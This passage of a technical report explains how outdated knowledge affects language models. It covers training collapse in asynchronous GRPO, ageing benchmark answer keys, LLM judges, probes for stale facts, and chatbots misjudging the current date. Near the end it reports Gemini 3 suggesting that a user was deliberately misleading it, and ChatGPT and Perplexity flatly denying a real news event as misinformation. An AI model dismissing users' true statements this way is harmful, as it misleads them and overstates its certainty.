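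The safe amount of lag depends on how much each update changes the policy. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026; first released in July 2026 as *Staleness-Learning Rate Scaling Laws for Asynchronous RLHF*) measured this relationship. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the policy write several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. The machines generating the responses received a fresh copy of the policy every S updates. The learning rate η (eta) sets the size of each update, so the gap between the copy and the policy being trained can grow to roughly S × η before the next copy arrives.

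The study trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows how many updates it took for training to collapse, meaning the policy lost its gains. Both models gave the same results.

| Updates between copies (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
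| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Two regularities stand out. Training was stable when S × η was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Longer runs with the 3-billion model narrowed the boundary to between 2.56 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The largest safe learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S, and a developer who doubles the interval between copies has to halve the learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate:

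updates before collapse = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η

The constant was twice as large for a third model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, so developers have to measure it for their own set-up. The rows match exactly partly because the study recorded collapse only when the writing machines received a new copy, so with S at 32, the earliest possible entry is 32.

The law comes from experiments with a constant learning rate, no correction for old responses, and only one run in most settings. A program could check the answers to the problems, so the experiments used no learned reward model. A run that does use one can have both asynchronous lag and an outdated reward model. Sending out new copies of the policy more often reduces the lag but does not update the reward model.

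Runs close to the boundary showed few early signs of collapse. With S at 32 and η at 10⁻⁷, training looked much like a stable run for most of its 320 updates. Agreement between the directions of the updates also rose only shortly before the collapse.

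## Outdated answer keys and automated judges

Developers often grade language models against an answer key, a list of questions with stored correct answers. They use keys in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and as a source of reward in training. A key goes out of date when the facts change, whereas a reward model can fall behind because the policy changes. The benchmark SelfAware, released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model loses a mark if it gives the current correct answer, India.

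### How an old key can reverse a ranking

Suppose 150 of the answers to a benchmark's 1,000 questions have changed since someone wrote the answer key. An older model gives the old answer to 90% of the questions, and a newer model gives the current answer to 90%. The other 10% of each model's answers were never correct.

| Model | Right on the 850 unchanged questions | Answers to the 150 changed questions | Score on the old key | Right today |
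|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 765 | 135 outdated, 15 never right | 900 | 765 |
| Newer | 765 | 135 current, 15 never right | 765 | 900 |

Under the old key, the older model scores 135 marks more than the newer one, when it should score 135 fewer. A model that gave the current answer to every question would score only 850. If 20 answers had changed instead of 150, the newer model would lose only 18 marks, so the old key could rank it below a worse model only if their correct scores were close.

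### Five ageing benchmarks

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how far five popular factual benchmarks had aged by July 2025, and how this affected the scores of eight models. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model picks out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change.
2. A program searches Wikipedia for the current answer.
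3. If Wikipedia doesn't have it, the program splits the question into smaller ones and searches the wider web, up to 15 times.
4. A language model checks whether the current answer, the answer in the key and each tested model's response agree.

The results give three measures, all calculated on the time-sensitive questions only:

- dataset drift score = share of questions whose stored answer differs from the current one
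- evaluation misleading rate = share for which a model gives the current answer and the key counts it as wrong
- temporal alignment gap = share of responses that match the current answer − share that match the key

If all 1,000 questions in the invented benchmark were time-sensitive, its drift score would be 15%. The newer model would have a misleading rate of 13.5% and a gap of +13.5 points, and the older model would have a gap of −13.5 points.

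| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score, as reported | Outdated share of the whole benchmark | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 22.1% |

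The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably errors. Each matches, to two decimal places, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B, one of the tested models, on the same benchmark. The scores also conflict with the results for GPT-4o-mini. On BoolQ, about 61% of its responses matched both the stored answer and the current answer, so at most 39% of the stored answers can be outdated. On Natural Questions, 35% of its responses matched one but not the other, so at least 35% of the stored answers must be outdated. The outdated share of the whole benchmark would then be at most 5.4% for BoolQ and at least 3.6% for Natural Questions.

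The other drift scores may be somewhat too high, because a wrong "current" answer usually makes the answer key look outdated. In a human check of 105 retrieved answers, about 10% were wrong.

A peer reviewer objected that outdated answers affected only about 3% of all questions or fewer in three of the five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues replied that whole-benchmark figures understate the bias, because it arises only in time-sensitive questions. The reviewer's figure is the relevant one for a leaderboard, which ranks models by their overall scores. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini loses about 4.5 points overall for current answers and gains 1.5 for outdated ones, a net loss of about three points. The time-sensitive questions matter more to someone who wants to know whether a model is up to date.

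On those questions, the rankings of real models do reverse. Llama 3.1 8B matched BoolQ's key 70% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 59%, but when Jiang and colleagues used current answers, Qwen led 64% to 58%. Across all of BoolQ, this changes the difference between the two models by only about 2.4 points.

BoolQ was designed as a reading test that pairs each question with a passage. Including the passage changed GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap from +4.4 to −14.9 points, because many passages contain outdated facts. BoolQ still works as a reading test, since a model taking one is supposed to follow the passage, but it is a poor test of current knowledge when the passages are included.

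### When an old key supplies the reward

An outdated key used in training can change a model's answers. Suppose a policy answers the population question eight times, giving "India" five times and "China" three times, and the key lists "China". Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the "China" responses score above the group's average of 3/8, so training makes them more likely and "India" less likely. If all eight responses had been "India", they would have received the same reward and provided no training signal. An outdated key therefore does the most harm when a model still gives a mix of old and new answers.

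The risk is greater for models that learn to search the web, because they can find newer answers than the key contains. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on questions from several collections, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and rewarded it for word overlap between its answer and the stored one. Before training, they used another language model to remove time-sensitive questions, among others, because these could give unreliable search results. The filter also protects up-to-date answers from being marked wrong, but it removes the questions for which searching is most useful.

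A second filter could have kept some questions with outdated answers. Zheng and colleagues dropped any question that the untrained model could answer without searching, which they judged by whether the stored answer appeared in any of ten attempts. If the time-sensitivity filter missed a question whose stored answer was outdated, the second filter would drop it if the model gave the old answer in any attempt, but keep it if the model gave only the new one.

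The best evidence that a faulty answer key damages training comes from medicine. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate clinical scores from patients' notes. They estimated that at least 27% of its test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. They trained two copies of Qwen3 8B that differed only in whether the reward came from the original answers or from recalculated ones. On 50 cases that physicians had worked out, which were those where the two keys disagreed most, the copy trained on recalculated answers averaged 51.9% late in training, compared with 38.4% for the other. On 887 cases graded with the recalculated key, the difference was 8.7 points.

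These answers were wrong from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm is done by answers that become outdated. But the training program can't distinguish an outdated answer from one that was never right, and both should affect the policy in the same way. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models can also learn false statements from a response whose final answer is correct. In multiple-choice tests of six models, recall of false statements from rewarded responses rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions left out of training. Models could learn an outdated statement from an otherwise correct response in the same way.

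### Judges with old knowledge

Developers often use a second language model as a judge because correct answers can be worded in many ways. Some judges have no answer key. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of detecting made-up answers, includes one that sees only the question and the response and looks for signs such as contradictions of widely known facts. A judge whose training data end in 2024 could mistake a true statement about the winner of a 2026 election for such a contradiction. If developers used its verdicts as the reward, the model being trained would learn to name the previous office-holder.

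Some training methods deliberately tie the reward to the model's existing knowledge. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards claims that are likely to lie within the original model's reliable knowledge. This discourages made-up claims, but probably also true claims about recent events.

Giving the judge a correct answer helps. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges grade poorly on questions they can't answer themselves, and that a weak judge with good reference answers agreed more closely with human graders than a strong judge with machine-written ones. But some judges override the answer they are given.

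In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges by replacing the stored answer with a different one and asking them only to check whether responses matched the replacement. The table shows how often four of the judges graded correctly on Natural Questions when the replacement was of the same type as the original, such as one person's name swapped for another's.

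| Judge | Original answer in the key | Replaced answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.7% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% |

Most errors were rejections of responses that matched the replacement answer. When the replacement matched the judge's own knowledge, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could do the task but relied too much on that knowledge. More explicit instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 37 to 22.5 points.

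This suggests that updating a key may not be enough if the judge is old. However, the replacement answers were false and sometimes absurd, and a judge may accept a plausible new office-holder more readily. The effect was also weaker for facts that change quickly. In a check of 192 answers about German law, Prior and colleagues found that their automated judge agreed with a legal expert most closely on recent amendments (Cohen's kappa 0.82), so old knowledge doesn't always make grading less reliable.

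No published experiment appears to have measured whether a judge with an earlier cutoff makes a policy learn outdated facts. The effect is inferred from evidence that judges favour answers that match their stored knowledge and that policies learn from faulty rewards. A direct test would train two copies of a policy with judges that differ only in their cutoff, then compare the copies on facts that changed between the two cutoffs.

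### Dated questions and validity intervals

The easiest remedy is to put a date in the question. The answer to "Which country had the most people in May 2022?" will not change, so scores from different years remain comparable. Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed, dated set of questions for this reason. But a model can answer a dated question correctly without knowing anything that has happened since that date.

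A key with validity intervals stores every answer with its start and end dates, and the grader uses the answer that applies on the date of the question. The grader can also use the key to distinguish stale recall, where the answer was once correct, from confabulation. If an end date is missing, an old answer looks current.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) measures how gaps in a reference record affect LLM judges. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited an internet standard that was still in force. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards. In some tests, they also saw a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed those old standards as still in force.

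| Judge | Outdated citations caught without the record, out of 24 | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that newer standards had updated but not replaced. A key should therefore give the date someone last checked each answer, and the judge should not treat a missing end date as proof that the answer still holds.

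### Judges that search

A judge with web search can look up facts newer than its training data. Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, has a grader that searches when the marking criteria mention things like current prices or elections. Search can also supply training rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method that checks each response against retrieved evidence and penalises any factual inconsistency.

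Letting the judge search the web makes each grade slower and more expensive, and the judge may find an outdated page. Results are also harder to repeat, because the same response can pass one day and fail the next. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) avoids a similar problem by training its search model on a 2022 copy of the web and connecting it to the live web only afterwards. If the answer key is equally old, the copied pages won't contradict it, but the model gets no practice with newer pages.

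Ye and colleagues used search to correct the answer key rather than to grade every response. A model with web search and a calculator worked out each answer five times without seeing the original, and they normally accepted a result only if at least four attempts agreed. Physicians then reviewed 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most. The physicians' answers agreed with the new ones in 74% of these cases and with the original ones in 20%.

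### What refreshing costs

Looking up new answers can be cheap. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 on the 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions, or about six cents each, not counting human checks. The bigger problem is that scores from before and after the update are no longer comparable.

In the invented benchmark, updating the key would lower the older model's score from 900 to 765, so a chart that combined scores from both keys would show a decline even though the model hadn't changed. In Ye and colleagues' study, the same responses from four leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower on the original key than on the corrected one, a larger difference than many new models achieve over their predecessors. The researchers still kept the original version as their baseline, partly because other published results used it.

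Developers can limit this loss by saving each model's responses. They can then grade the old responses with the new key without running the old model, which may no longer be available. This works when only the answers have changed, but new questions require running the old model again. Developers can also compare models from different years by separately scoring the questions whose answers haven't changed. In the invented benchmark, both models get 765 of these 850 questions right, so the whole difference between their scores comes from the 150 facts that changed.

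For training, it is safest to leave out time-sensitive questions or add a date to them, since a wrong reward changes the model itself. To measure how current a model's knowledge is, developers need an up-to-date answer key, and they should publish the key's version and date with every score.

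## Whether a model's internal signals reveal outdated knowledge

A chatbot or AI judge with old knowledge would do less harm if the model's internal signals showed which of its facts were out of date. Low confidence can help flag made-up answers, because models tend to be less sure of them, but it is less likely to flag outdated facts, which the model usually learned well. For example, thousands of texts named a country's former prime minister, so the model recalls that name much as it recalls the capital of Germany.

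### Why confidence catches guesses better than old facts

When a model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model gives one name a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.33 nats. If it splits the probability equally among ten names, the entropy is about 2.30 nats. A developer can set a threshold and treat any answer with higher entropy as unreliable. To measure semantic entropy, the developer has the model answer the same question several times and checks how much the answers differ in meaning. Both measures can catch guesses, which tend to vary. They are less useful for an outdated fact, because the model may name the same former office-holder every time.

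Researchers usually compare such measures by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case of the kind they want to find scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. Suppose two outdated facts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three current ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The outdated fact scores higher in five of the six pairs of one outdated and one current fact, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

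Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that how well detectors catch a model's factual errors depends on where the errors come from. They put 12,293 factual questions to each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the output more than it did for an average correct answer, they classed the error as "associated", and otherwise as "unassociated". An example of an associated error is the statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that many texts mention alongside him. For Llama, existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Training the model to decline to answer worked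 for 82% of the unassociated errors and 33% of the associated ones.

These questions did not specifically test outdated facts, but the same difficulty probably applies to them, because the link between an office and its former holder is at least as strong as the one between Obama and Chicago.

Asking the model what it knows is not a reliable alternative. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but the model kept answering that it knew facts from up to the first quarter of 2023. For GPT-5, the two dates coincided, but it got 76% of the facts right while reporting that it knew only 38%.

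### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues looked inside language models for a signal that a fact had changed. They wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They asked six open models these questions and compared the answers with dated lists from Wikidata of who held each role. The table shows their five main categories, with examples from Llama 2, whose training data end in September 2022.

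| Category | Did the correct holder take over after the cutoff? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The correct holder | Mark Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, instead of Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 |
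| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name not on the list | Slaven Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

"Stale recall" here covers only answers that were already out of date when the model's training data ended. Tuchel is an example, because he had left Paris Saint-Germain in December 2020 and the training data probably named his successors too. Wolf was still governor when Llama 2's training data ended, so his name is the typical outdated answer, but it is classed as "obsolete-current".

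Average entropy was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed an average of 55% of stale recalls, ranging from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5, which produced only 18 stale recalls. About 31% of stale recalls had lower entropy than the median correct answer. That share would be 50% if entropy were unrelated to staleness, so entropy helps somewhat. These figures exclude the obsolete-current answers, which may be harder to catch because the name was still correct at the cutoff.

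The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. These are the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text. The probe calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the first meaningful piece of the answer, and w contains one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ, as in direct preference optimisation, to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that the score is high when the correct holder took over after the model's cutoff and low otherwise. A penalty keeps most of the weights small. The researchers held back a fifth of the facts to test the probe on posts it had not seen.

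| Model | Training data end | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Eleven other methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 across the six models. Most of them measure the model's confidence, and three use its activations to estimate truth or uncertainty. When the researchers trained one of these three on the same labels as their probe, its average rose from 0.53 to 0.82, so most of the probe's advantage comes from the labels.

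The comparison puts the confidence measures at a disadvantage because the task was to predict whether a post had a new holder. Entropy is meant to predict whether an answer is wrong, and the models made many mistakes about posts whose holder had not changed. Of Llama 2's 3,511 answers, 1,611 were classed as made-up answers about unchanged facts. High entropy is therefore a weak sign of change, even if it can help to separate stale answers from correct ones.

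Elbadry and colleagues also argue that methods based on confidence or truth must fail, because the probe's direction in activation space is nearly at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. Its cosines with them were at most 0.136 in size, where 0 is a right angle. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. The researchers therefore also removed the other two directions from the activations and retrained the probe, which changed its AUROC by at most 0.001. Removing ten directions for correctness or for uncertainty changed it by little more than 0.01. This is good evidence that the probe isn't just measuring confidence, but it doesn't show what the probe does measure.

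A probe with an AUROC of 0.89, the average for the six probes, would still raise many false alarms in use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions concern facts that have changed, and the scores for changed and unchanged facts follow normal curves with the same spread. A threshold that flags 10% of the unchanged facts would catch about 67 of the changed ones and raise 90 false alarms. The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The four kinds of fact all change on clear dates, unlike scientific opinion. Users of closed models can't run the probe, because it needs access to the activations.

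### The year in the question

A question about 2025 is more likely to have a new answer than one about 2012, so a probe could score well just by detecting the year. Without a control for this, the six probes had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. Elbadry and colleagues then trained and tested them only on questions about years at least one year after each model's cutoff. This lowered the average AUROC by 0.07 and gave the results in the table.

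The control reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With Llama 2, a fact in a question about 2026 has still had two more years to change than one in a question about 2024. Models with later cutoffs have fewer years after the cutoff to compare, and their probes did worse. The year in the question may explain part of that difference, but those probes also had fewer changed facts to learn from.

Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs, so each fact was out of date for the earlier model but not for the later one. On 618 questions put to Llama 2 and Mistral, the probability that the probe gave Llama 2 the higher score was 0.998. Across twelve pairs of models, the probability that the earlier model scored higher was never below 0.975. Because the prompts were identical, they conclude that the probe reads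 the model's own knowledge.

That conclusion is too strong, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. Probes that read only the year, and nothing about the post or its holder, would produce the same difference in scores. For a question about 2024 whose answer changed in 2023, Llama 2's probe would give a high score, because many answers for 2024 are labeled as new for that model. Qwen 2.5's probe would give a low score, because its labels are based on a cutoff in June 2024 and few answers for that year are labeled as new.

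Even if the difference comes from the models, it may not be about the particular fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model's verb tenses imply a "current year" close to the end of its training data. A question about 2024 may therefore register as being about the future in Llama 2 and the present in Qwen 2.5.

The test of one pair of models probably also included some questions used to train the probes, because it used 985 questions and a fifth of the data set is only about 700.

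### What the probe could be reading

A model can contain evidence that a change was likely even if the change happened after its training data were written. When Llama 2's training data ended, Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, was in his second term, and the state doesn't allow a third in a row. The election to replace him was two months away, and newspapers had covered the candidates for months. A probe that gave a high score to the question about Pennsylvania's governor could have picked up signs of a coming change without any record of the change itself.

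How often a post changes hands is one possible sign that a model's knowledge of who holds it is outdated. A football club may replace its coach every season, while a company can keep the same owner for decades. Models represent differences of this kind. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes to separate changeable facts from fixed ones, and the probes were 74% to 89% accurate on kinds of fact they had not seen in training. A classifier given only the wording of the sentences was 60% to 64% accurate. All four kinds of fact in the drift study can change, so the probe would need to make a finer distinction, such as between posts that change hands often and posts that rarely do.

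Training data contains few texts about an incumbent appointed a month before the cutoff and many about one near the end of a second term. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) report in *Fresh in memory* that activations can reflect such differences. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in turn, replacing real people's names with invented ones so that earlier training could not help. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy. Longer training on a set moved its activations further in the "recent" direction, so the signal reflects the amount of exposure as well as its timing. Ordinary pretraining shuffles the texts, which leaves mainly differences in the amount of exposure.

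Elbadry and colleagues' own experiments point to a third explanation, competition between remembered names. They averaged the models' activations when recalling an outdated head of government, subtracted the average for correct answers, and treated the difference as a direction. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% of answers from three other models, so these models hardly use it when they answer. Adding a large amount of it during stale recall made the outdated name less likely in all five models tested, while the current holder's name scored about the same or higher.

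Adding the direction to correct answers also lowered the score of the correct name, and in three of the five models it raised the scores of past holders. A direction that represented staleness should have had a different effect, so the researchers conclude that this one represents how strongly other names compete with the answer.

This evidence is indirect because the direction they added was not the probe's own set of weights. They compared adding the direction with adding its reverse, but report no comparison with a random direction of the same size. That control matters because a random direction can also change answers. In a similar experiment in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), adding a meaningful direction changed between 29% and 62% of outdated answers to the newer name, but adding a random direction of the same size also changed between 18% and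 31%.

Competition between names would still explain how a probe can predict a change that the model never saw. A club that has often replaced its coach leaves many names in the training data, and it is likely to replace its coach again. The number of competing names, the turnover rate and the incumbent's time in the post are therefore related, so a probe that detects any one of them would also carry some information about the others.

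### Which explanations the controls exclude

In all six models, the probe gave low scores to anachronisms, which are answers that name a former holder of a post that hasn't changed hands since the cutoff. So the probe doesn't simply detect that the model has named a former holder. This control can't rule out that the probe detects how often a post changes hands, because posts that didn't change after the cutoff may also be the more stable ones.

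The drift study reports no comparison with a classifier given only the kind of post, how often it has changed hands and the incumbent's time in office. Such a comparison can change the result considerably. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that tests of a model's self-knowledge often mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the cutoff. A probe can then appear to detect wrong answers when it only recognises recent topics. Kazei added obscure questions about the past and compared each probe with classifiers given only the question and its category. For Qwen3 1.7B, activations improved the prediction of correct answers by only 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions, so some models' activations do contain information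 about correctness that the question alone does not provide.

The closest thing to a contrary result comes from Hossain and colleagues, who studied changes that happened before the cutoff. They collected 8,746 cases in which one person had replaced another in a position, and looked for those where a model preferred the old name but switched to the new one when the question included a date, so it had learned both. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 596 cases, or about 7%. They trained a linear probe to detect these conflicts, but its AUROC on positions it had not seen was only 0.47 to 0.66 across four models.

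If activations clearly showed competition between names, this probe should have done better. But the studies differ in several ways. Hossain and colleagues used models without chat training, read the activations before the answer began, and had few examples of conflict to train the probe on. Every post in their data had changed holder at least once, so their probe couldn't succeed by recognising posts that never change. Some of the drift probe's accuracy may come from making that easier distinction.

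Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the drift probe. In related work, *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated two studies that had reached conflicting conclusions about changeable facts, and traced the conflict to differences in how the studies built their data sets and scored the models.

### Separating detection from forecasting

A model can detect a change only if it has some information that the change happened, such as a little news in its training data from the final weeks before the cutoff. Forecasting requires only evidence that a change was likely. Three experiments could show whether the probe detects changes or forecasts them.

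The simplest test of whether a probe detects a model's knowledge or only features of the question is to train the probe with a false cutoff. Researchers would take Llama 2's activations but label the questions as if its training data had ended in June 2024. A probe that detects Llama 2's knowledge should do worse with the false labels. If it does just as well, it is probably relying on the question.

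A second experiment would pair posts of the same kind, with the same past turnover and with incumbents who had served equally long at the cutoff. In each pair, one incumbent would have died or resigned unexpectedly after the cutoff, and the other would have stayed. A forecast could not distinguish the two. If the probe could, the training data would have to contain news from after the stated cutoff, which can happen when a developer states the cutoff incorrectly.

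Researchers could vary one feature at a time by training a model on invented posts, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with invented names. Some posts could have many past holders and a new incumbent, and others few past holders and a long-serving incumbent, with the same number of training texts for each. The probe's scores would then show whether it tracks turnover, time in office or the number of names. If the researchers tossed a coin after training to decide which posts had changed hands, no probe could do better than chance, because the model would contain no information about the result.

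### Predicting how long a fact will last

Forecasts of when a fact will go out of date can be useful even without access to a model's activations. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained a separate language model to read a statement and predict how long it would remain true. For example, "The last Summer Olympics were in Athens" was true for four years. On real search questions, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the actual duration, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicted the average. The average error was still about eight years, probably because some facts last for decades and wrong predictions for those can be off by many years.

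One study used predictions of how long facts would stay true to correct the confidence of systems trained on answers from 2018. Of 322 questions, 157 had a different answer by 2021, and one system's accuracy fell from 36% to 17%. If more time had passed since training than a fact was predicted to last, the method lowered the system's confidence in its answer. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 50% to 60%.

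In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested how well a question's wording and a model's own uncertainty indicate whether the answer can change. Linguists labeled each of their 4,757 questions as "evergreen" or changeable. A small classifier that used only the question's text reached an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gave 0.64. Two measures of uncertainty, entropy and perplexity, had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 with the same labels in 11 language models. But knowing that a fact can change does not show whether a given answer is wrong. The classifier's output alone predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on six sets of questions.

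Databases can use a similar forecast to remove old entries. *HALO* (2025) estimates a half-life for each fact from how often related facts have changed, and discards the fact once its estimated validity falls below a threshold. Half-lives can vary widely even within one source. In Karhade's Wikipedia data, the median lifetime was 3,740 days for summary-box entries and 46 days for an article's opening sentence, although many changes to opening sentences are probably rewording.

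Zhang and Choi's method ignores when a fact began, which is a weakness for facts about office-holders. Suppose a governor with a four-year term had served three years when the training data ended. The model's answer about who is governor will probably be out of date a year later, but the method would not lower confidence in it until four years had passed. The start date wouldn't matter under the constant-rate model, where a change is equally likely at any time. But terms of office end on a schedule, so a good forecast needs both the date the holder took office and the usual length of the term.

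## Knowing today's date and warning the user

A forecast of how long a fact will last is useful only to a system that knows how much time has passed. A language model has no clock, and nothing in its parameters shows whether a conversation is taking place in the week of release or two years later. To avoid giving an outdated answer, a chatbot has to complete five steps:

1. Learn today's date.
2. Compare it with the end of its training data.
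3. Judge whether the answer could have changed in between.
4. If so, search for newer information, provided it has a search tool.
5. Tell the user what remains uncertain.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Karpathy told it the year was 2025 and tried to prove it. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model dismissed each attempt and suggested he was deliberately misleading it. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, it accepted the date only once it could look online, and then wrote that it was suffering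 from "a massive case of temporal shock".

The correct date was in the conversation, but the model failed to use it because it treated the end of its training data as the present. That is a poor guess even when a model isn't given the date. If a developer releases a model four months after its training data end and people use it evenly for 18 months, the average conversation takes place 13 months after the cutoff. Karpathy's conversation took place about 11 months after the end of Gemini 3's training data, which is close to that average.

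### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett of WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, which they could only have done by searching.

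WIRED described the errors as expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). On 5 January, its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers attributed the errors to ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

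One repeated question can't show how often this happens, and the conditions had changed. Marcus got correct answers from ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem. Whether or not it had, the cutoff did not prevent a correct answer. Perplexity's spokesperson instead attributed its error to the system flagging the question as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center takes to mean that the system devoted less computing power to it.

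ChatGPT and Perplexity also failed to warn the user that they might be out of date. They presented the lack of any record as proof that the event hadn't happened, although a chatbot that hasn't searched can still say that it doesn't know what happened this morning.

### Rejecting true news and accepting false claims

A model's training data contain no reports of events after the cutoff, so the lack of a report is no evidence of whether a later event happened. A user's question about the event is some evidence that it did, because people ask about a capture, for example, far more often if there has been one.

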